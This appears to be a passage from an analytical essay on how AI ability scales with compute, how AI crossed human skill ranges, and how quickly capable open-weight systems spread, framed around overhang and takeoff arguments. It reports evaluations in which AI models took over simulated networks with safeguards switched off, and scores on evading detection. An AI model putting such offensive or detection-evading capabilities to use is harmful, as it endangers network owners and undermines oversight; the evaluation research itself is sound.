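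Jones wondered whether the ratings would jump at some point, which might mean that a model had discovered a key idea, but they never did. Because the models ranged from random to perfect play, this is some of the clearest evidence against a critical size, although Jones cautions that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same steady relationship in Connect Four and Pentago. Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute at least half of the historical improvement in computer chess and Go to computing power, including the algorithmic changes needed to use it.

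The gain in playing strength from ten times more compute differs enormously between games. At 500 points per tenfold increase, AlphaGo Zero's climb from 2400 to 4000 would have taken about 1,600 times the compute, rather than three times. Games are good evidence that ability rises smoothly with compute, but this variation makes them a poor guide to how fast it rises in other kinds of work.

### Brain size and intelligence

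Greenblatt gets his highest estimate, 2 to 6 SDs per tenfold increase in compute, from human brains. One SD of brain volume is about 12 per cent, and people whose brains are that much larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. Twenty successive increases of 12 per cent make a brain about ten times larger, so a tenfold increase would add 20 × 0.3, or 6 SDs. Carl Shulman's estimate that doubling the human brain would add about two SDs implies nearly the same gain.

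This assumes training compute is proportional to brain size. If the data grows with the network, as in compute-optimal training, the slope falls to 3.

The result also depends on how strongly brain size correlates with intelligence (0 is no relationship, 1 a perfect one). According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a research review, one analysis of more than 8,000 people found a correlation of 0.24. A reanalysis limited to healthy adults found 0.31, or 0.39 when it included only the studies with better intelligence tests. A single British sample of 18,426 people gave 0.276. The introduction to *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites a large study that found only 0.19 for problem-solving that doesn't rely on prior knowledge, and suggests that older estimates were too high partly because researchers were more likely to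 publish strong results. The summaries disagreed so much that Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of over 26,000 people to find out how much of the disagreement came from the choice of method.

Putting the lowest and highest of these correlations into Greenblatt's calculation gives about 4 to 8 SDs per tenfold increase in brain size. If data grows as well, that becomes 2 to 4 SDs per tenfold increase in compute.

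A correlation doesn't show what would happen if someone enlarged a brain and changed nothing else. Greenblatt notes that a person with few harmful mutations may have a brain that is both larger and healthier. A comment on *scaling laws vs individual differences*, a LessWrong post, adds that the insulation of nerve fibres and the cells' energy supply also affect intelligence. Men's and women's brains differ substantially in average size, but their average intelligence differs very little or not at all. The calculation also extrapolates from ordinary people to a brain ten times larger, some 20 SDs outside the range of the data. Greenblatt gives it less weight than the results from AI, though it raises his overall estimate.

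### IQ points

The 2026 LessWrong essay that put the human range at close to two orders of magnitude estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points (3.3 standard deviations). Its plausible range is 25 to 100 points (1.7 to 6.7 standard deviations).

The essay compares the rise in IQ that takes people from failing to succeeding with the rise in effective compute that does the same for AI systems. On a typical IQ question, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points. On a typical AI benchmark, scores rise from 10 to 90 per cent with about a tenfold increase in effective compute. If both curves measure the same kind of difficulty, 50 IQ points correspond to a tenfold increase. Nearly all people fall within 45 points of the average, so the human range covers 90 points and corresponds to a factor of about 63, the source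 of the roughly hundredfold figure. If a tenfold increase corresponded to 25 points instead, the range would be about 4,000-fold, and if it corresponded to 100 points, the range would be only eightfold.

A reader objected that people design benchmarks to produce such curves. Nobody publishes a benchmark that existing models already pass, and designers choose the difficulty so that scores don't reach the top too soon. The reader thought the curves would look basically the same however fast AI was improving. The reply was that the curves are simplest when plotted against the logarithm of compute. That may justify a logarithmic scale, but it doesn't justify the figure of 50 points, which depends on the width of the curves.

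The essay also compares people's results on single questions with AI results on whole benchmarks. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a wider curve than most of its individual questions, so correcting for this mismatch would raise the estimate.

Actual IQ tests suggest a lower figure. TrackingAI, a project by Maxim Lott, gives AI models questions kept offline so that the answers are less likely to be in their training data. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, that is 1.0 to 1.3 SDs per tenfold increase, very close to Greenblatt's result from exams. The essay considers this an underestimate, because a model can be very good at some kinds of question long before it can answer others, which slows the rise in its overall score. That is reasonable, but the slowdown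 is a real feature of how AI improves, so any forecast of when AI will be better than people at *most* tasks has to include it.

### Converting three times and a hundred times

The table uses three slopes from this range. The first two result columns show the gain from a given increase in compute, and the other two show the compute needed for a given gain.

| Gain per tenfold | Gain from 3× compute | Gain from 100× compute | Compute for 1 SD | Compute for 6 SDs |
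|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 SDs | 0.6 SDs | 2.4 SDs | 7× | 100,000× |
| 3 SDs | 1.4 SDs | 6 SDs | 2× | 100× |
| 6 SDs | 2.9 SDs | 12 SDs | 1.5× | 10× |

In Greenblatt's profession of two million people, the best person is about five SDs above the median. If "clearly better than the best people" means one SD above the best person, an AI that matches the median member needs to gain six SDs to become superhuman, while an AI that already matches the best person needs to gain only one.

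Two forecasters could therefore agree on a slope of 3 and still differ widely on how much compute is needed. One who starts counting when AI equals the best experts would say that doubling the compute is enough, while one who starts at the median would say it takes a hundred times as much. Much of the apparent disagreement over compute may come from this choice of starting point.

Tripling compute would not take an AI from the median to superhuman level at any of these slopes. Even at 6 SDs per tenfold increase, it would move a median AI only to about 3,700th place in the profession. At 1.2 SDs, even an AI that already equals the best person would fall just short of superhuman level after a tripling. A hundredfold increase at that slope would take such an AI well past everyone, but a median one only to about 16,000th place.

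Greenblatt also offers a version based on ranks, in which a tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank by a factor of 20. Tripling the compute would move it from 100th place to about 24th. A twentyfold improvement in rank equals about 1.4 SDs for someone one SD above the median, but only about 0.7 for the 63rd best person. Greenblatt expects the rank version to be more accurate near the top of the human range, where AI has historically improved more slowly than the SD version predicts, and the SD version to be more accurate above that range.

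### Raw compute without better algorithms

Most of these slopes are for effective compute, which includes better algorithms. A developer who suddenly gets more chips gains only raw compute, so the relevant slope is the one with algorithms held fixed.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, matches METR's task lengths with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ten times more compute was associated with tasks five times longer, or 3.2 times longer among the four GPT models in the data. Newer models also had better algorithms, which is why the title includes "kind of". For example, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks.

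Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separated the effect of compute from that of methods by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share nearly the same methods. In Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, the length of tasks the models could complete grew as compute to the power 0.454. Tripling compute multiplied task length by about 1.7, a tenfold increase by 2.8, and a hundredfold increase by eight. The curve levelled off a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the task lengths from benchmark scores, and ran METR's own tasks only on the Llama models.

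Greenblatt guesses that doubling the task length is worth about 0.7 SDs among software engineers, though he calls this a wild guess. If he is right, a 2.8-fold increase in task length is worth about one SD on the human scale.

A simple model of long tasks predicts a smaller gain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as a series of steps that all have to succeed, so halving the chance of an error at each step doubles the length of task an AI can complete. If errors fall in proportion to the prediction error in Chinchilla's scaling law, halving them takes about 90 times the compute, and a tenfold increase would make the tasks only 1.4 times longer. Whitfill and colleagues measured a gain well above that. This may be because larger models improve faster at the steps that matter than at predicting text, or because they catch more of their own mistakes.

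*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within three families of Llama models, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points on average. At that rate, tripling compute would cover about a sixth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a hundredfold increase would cover about three quarters. OpenAI covered the whole distance with much less than a hundredfold increase in training compute, so better methods must have provided most of the gain.

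Ho and colleagues also fitted a conversion from their scale to task length, by which a gain of 0.39 points corresponds to tasks about four times longer. The figure ranges from 2.8 to 5.5 times across the three families. The lower end agrees with Whitfill and colleagues' result, but the two results aren't fully independent because both teams used the Llama 3.1 models.

The largest comparison of this kind covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the effect of compute on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, while holding the developer and release period constant. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. For a model that gets half the questions right, three times more compute would raise the score to 59 per cent,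 ten times more to 69 per cent and a hundred times more to 83 per cent.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to their training compute. This seems to conflict with the example of GPT-5, but their data end with GPT-4.5 as the top model and so miss the progress OpenAI made afterwards through better reasoning. They also found that efficiency varied greatly even among models from the same developer. A model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, so the average slope is a poor guide to any single model.

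Gains look smaller on office work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), experts graded written and analytical work by people and AI models on a seven-point scale. People working alone averaged 3.52, and the best models averaged over 6. Ten times more training compute raised the models' grade by 0.51 points. Based on the experiment's other figures, one SD of human grades was about 1.8 points, so the gain was only about 0.3 SDs per tenfold increase in compute, even with the effect of better algorithms included. This may be partly because human grades vary with effort and the grader as well as ability, which makes the SD larger. A scale that stops at seven also leaves little room above the best people.

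When people edited the AI's work, the benefit of more compute disappeared. Their grades averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the output of weak models and made that of the strongest ones worse. Merali (2024), an earlier paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did find better results with larger models in an experiment with 300 translators. For each tenfold increase in compute, the translators' grades rose by 0.18 SDs and they worked 12.3 per cent faster.

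Converting slopes for effective compute into slopes for raw compute is also hard, because nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, compared with the usual estimate of about three. Suppose ability rises by one SD a year while raw compute grows fourfold. The slope is then about 0.9 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute if algorithms improve threefold a year, but only 0.4 to 0.6 if they improve at the rates MIRI estimates.

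A new method can also change how fast ability grows. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI ability have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A growth rate measured before or after such a change may not hold after the next one.

The results from AI models suggest that ten times more compute adds about one SD, and possibly less for raw compute. The estimates of three SDs or more come from brains, a single run of a Go program, and a comparison between the widths of two kinds of curve. On the direct evidence, tripling compute adds about half an SD, which would be a noticeable improvement without making the system a different kind of mind.

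### Beyond the best humans

Nearly all of this evidence comes from below or within the human range, and the slope could change above that range. Games show that the slope doesn't have to fall to zero. Greenblatt estimates that the best Go program anyone could build with 10^25 FLOP would have 1,000 to 100 million times the effective compute needed to beat the best human. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. If a million people play Go seriously on each Earth, that player would be about three SDs better than the best real one, which implies a gain of at least 0.4 to 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute above human level. The gain could be much higher, since the program might be far stronger than that player.

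Whether such gains matter depends on what people need from the system. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat any chess champion. Improving chess programs still raises their ratings, but it hardly changes their chance of beating a human, which is already close to 100 per cent.

Returns to compute can look worse than they are on measures with a maximum score. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 per cent. It estimated that a trillion-dollar budget would raise the share only to 90 per cent. Users had already exceeded those rates by finding better ways to use existing models. CSET also noted that a small gain could make a valuable or dangerous ability usable for the first time.

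Go programs, unlike most AI systems, can produce their own training data by playing, and the rules determine who won. Language models learned much of what they can do from human writing. The LessWrong essay argues that catching up with people is easier than surpassing them, because text by people with IQs between 50 and 150 contains few examples of how someone with an IQ of 200 would think. Some of the extra data for a larger run would have to be better than anything people have written, and making it could take more compute than training on it.

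On this account, more compute should keep bringing large gains where a computer can check the answer, and smaller gains elsewhere. The essay predicts that AI will be furthest ahead of people in mathematics and programming, and less far ahead in subjects such as geology, creative writing or urban planning. Genewein and colleagues list a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which is consistent with this because a model can practise mathematics and have its work checked.

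Because AI's abilities are uneven, it is less clear when it becomes superhuman. A system that is six standard deviations above the human median in half of a profession's tasks and at the median in the rest averages three above, but it is not yet superhuman across the profession. How much more compute it needs depends on its weaker abilities. The newest models are still uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

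The value of an extra SD also varies. Greenblatt notes that in AI research, the best scientists at a company achieve much more with the same compute than the median ones, so returns show no sign of diminishing near the top of the human range. The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption in its forecasting model. In that model, an AI's skill at choosing experiments rises by a fixed number of SDs with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and the value of that skill rises exponentially with the number of SDs.

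If that holds, gaining half an SD from a tripled training run could speed up research noticeably, even though it would barely change the AI's rank. But a gap of six SDs above the best scientist is larger than the gap between the median scientist and the best, and Greenblatt accepts that the returns could fall sharply soon after AI leaves the human range. He suggests measuring how long AI takes to go from the level of a laboratory's median researcher to that of its best, then extrapolating from that pace, allowing for any help AI was already giving. This method would avoid the need to convert compute into ability, but nobody can use it until AI has covered most of the distance from median to best.

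## How AI has crossed the human range so far

AI has already gone from beginner to champion level in some fields much narrower than AI research, and AI Impacts (2020) worked out how long this took. Chess programs needed around 50 years and Go programs more than 30. Image classifiers needed only three years, but they covered a shorter range, from the level of untrained people to that of people trained in the task.

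### Chess and Go

By 1957 a chess program was playing at a rating of about 800, typical of a beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the end of the crossing of the human range to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall.

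Over those 49 years, the best programs gained about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the top rating was 3558, a further gain of about 47 points a year. The early ratings come from a graph without sources, so the comparison is rough. Still, chess programs seem to have passed the best humans at about the same pace as they had passed weaker players.

Chess programs also needed a large increase in compute to cross the human range. If hardware became ten times cheaper every five years, a dollar bought about six billion times as much calculation in 2006 as in 1957, and algorithms improved as well. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a forum post about later versions of the program Stockfish, attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the gain in playing strength to hardware and the rest to software. Nothing in this history suggests that two or three times as much compute would take a program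 from the level of an ordinary player to that of a champion.

In Go, programs passed human beginners some time before 1987 and the best professionals in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AlphaGo Zero, whose method and hardware were ready before the run began, passed the best human players in about a day of training. This is the closest any game has come to the abrupt transition that overhang forecasters describe. But DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo had beaten a top professional in 2016, so the fast run repeated an advance that had taken the field decades.

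### From ChatGPT to expert-level work

Improving a chess program doesn't make it better at anything else, so general-purpose models are a fairer test of the argument. A reasonable starting point is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and large numbers of people began using one system for writing, programming and answering questions.

AI was at first far from expert level. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of government testing, up to late 2025. The best models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about 50 per cent by 2025. Over the same period, their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. By 2025 a model had also completed a cybersecurity task that can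 require ten years of experience, and models had outscored PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge.

METR's time horizons cover a longer period. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 50% probability. The table combines figures from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's work.

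| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew more than 20,000-fold in seven years, doubling about every six months. Growth has sped up, from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year recently, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is no longer cheap to expand.

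METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a definite date. A hyperbolic curve should fit well if AI were approaching a point where progress runs away. The test predates most of the recent acceleration.

The horizons have also become harder to measure. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and estimated how long the others take. The people it timed were skilled professionals, but they were new to the project, as a freelancer would be. A model with a two-hour horizon can still be reliable at some two-hour tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always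 failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

AI now performs at or above expert level in one part of theoretical physics, solving problems with checkable answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given web search and the ability to run programs but no hints, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but corrected this after the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions.

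Chandra and colleagues think some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. But they chose problems that extend known techniques, and physicists also have to decide what is worth calculating. In the team's experience, AI agents have poor taste in problems and don't readily switch to an easier, equally interesting question when they get stuck. Agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

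AI has solved mathematical problems that no mathematician had solved. In 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the "dying percolation conjecture", a long-standing question about connections in random networks. Some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical training.

Four years is fast compared with chess, but slow if, as the argument claims, the first broadly useful AI is close to a critical size. At the estimated growth rate of tenfold a year, effective compute increased about 10,000-fold over that period. The transition also isn't complete, since none of the six models in Epoch AI's November 2026 test met its standard for an employee. If a small increase in scale had turned useful AI into superhuman AI, calculation, proof, office work and scientific judgement should have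 improved together, within a generation or so of models. Instead, some of these skills reached expert level years apart, and others haven't reached it yet.

People who believe in a critical size can reply that AI hasn't reached it. Nothing in the last four years rules this out, but they would have to give up the premise that useful AI first appears close to the critical size. They would also need a new reason to think AI is close to it now.

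### Sudden gains in cybersecurity

Progress within a single field has sometimes been much more abrupt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over simulated computer networks without help. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cybersecurity tasks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to take over. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten.

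AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models had defeated it by December. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

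Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. These conditions don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The change from no successes to all successes looks like a threshold partly because AISI scores the test as pass or fail, and a model passes only if it takes over the network. Suppose a job has 32 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about 3 per cent of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 72 per cent. Real models can often recover from a mistake, but a small gain in reliability at each step can still greatly increase how often they finish.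 On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average and Mythos Preview completed 22.

Separate tests of narrower skills also show smaller differences. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged success rates of 94 and 85 per cent in two categories, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent in both. In a third category, avoiding detection, Sol scored 51 per cent and Astra 52 per cent. The trend across many tasks and years is smoother still. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

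So a fairly steady improvement in the underlying skills can produce a sudden change in what a model achieves. This local threshold matters a great deal to the owner of a network, who cares whether an attack succeeds rather than how many steps the attacker completed. But it is weaker evidence for a critical size, because the same model did not jump in every skill, even within cybersecurity.

### How much compute the sudden gains took

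A short transition would be more plausible if gains like these came from a small increase in training compute. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has not published that of Mythos Preview. Outsiders can also only guess at the sizes of these models. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has disclosed that it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* places that near the top of the possible range for Anthropic's Opus models and near the bottom of the range for Mythos. If that is right, Mythos Preview's advance over Opus 4.6 probably came with an increase in model size.

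Outside estimates, which are more reliable for older models, show that the largest known training run grew about 25-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025. OpenAI did not continue its earlier hundredfold increases in training compute. Another such increase for GPT-5 would have required 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. An analyst told Transformer that this would have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months.

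In late 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which gives the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. These numbers are the closest substitute for compute figures. Log-perplexity is the prediction error that scaling laws describe, measured here after pretraining, on a fixed set of data that the models had not seen. The table adds one figure from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

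| Log-perplexity | Model | What OpenAI saw at that level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Unnamed | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |

The last row shows something close to a threshold. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, but the important results began after it upgraded to the model at 0.76. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and he expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.7.

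But the figures also show that ability can grow a great deal while prediction error hardly changes. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning, which the measure doesn't capture. Prediction error began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop was very large by GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI's help.

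GPT-6 Astra's performance without written reasoning fits this account. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, when answering immediately, the model can do tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Earlier in 2026, the same team had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra scored close to the maximum on the tests, but it suggests that the model itself improved sharply, not just its use of extra thinking time.

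The fall in prediction error can't be reliably converted into compute, partly because the result depends on the floor, the error that would remain however much compute was used. If the error above the floor shrinks with effective compute at the rate in the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes slightly less than three times the effective compute with a floor of zero, but about 125 times with a floor of 0.65. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is, according to Mint's *Explained*, but doesn't expect it to be zero, so three is too low. The upper figure is no more reliable, because the Chinchilla constants come from small models trained on ordinary text, while OpenAI's test data is a snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains.

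The published figures therefore don't show whether the gains of 2026 required a few times as much effective compute or a hundred times as much. They would be far more informative if OpenAI published the training compute next to each score. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

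### How quickly many capable systems appear

The other half of the overhang argument is that capable systems will soon be numerous. The number beyond the developer's own copies depends on rival developers and on open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own hardware.

Rivals can catch up very quickly. Within weeks of AISI's report on Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the same tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thinks cyber-attack abilities are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that keeps pace with those improvements will acquire these abilities without aiming to.

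Open-weight models take months to match the scores of closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind when they came out, so the lag has not changed dramatically since 2024.

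The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But AISI cautioned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would make the same jumps as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

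Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. On TheoPhysEval, which used unpublished problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, compared with 27 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 21 for GLM-5.3. Neither of those two was the strongest open-weight model by December.

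Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened access to rented chips and American developers have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

Anyone who has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup needs at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server is much weaker. A downloaded model can spread across the world in a day, but the number of copies running still depends on who has the hardware.

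A lag of a few months matters more when progress is abrupt. If task lengths grow tenfold a year, a model 93 days behind can still do tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, which is not a huge disadvantage. On Zero Energy, by contrast, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in one generation. These lags also start from public release, and a laboratory may have had the ability privately for some time before that.

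With a lag of three to seven months, other people would have downloadable versions of the early systems well before the end of an eighteen-month takeoff. If the takeoff lasted only weeks, almost all the capable systems would be copies belonging to the first developer to build one.
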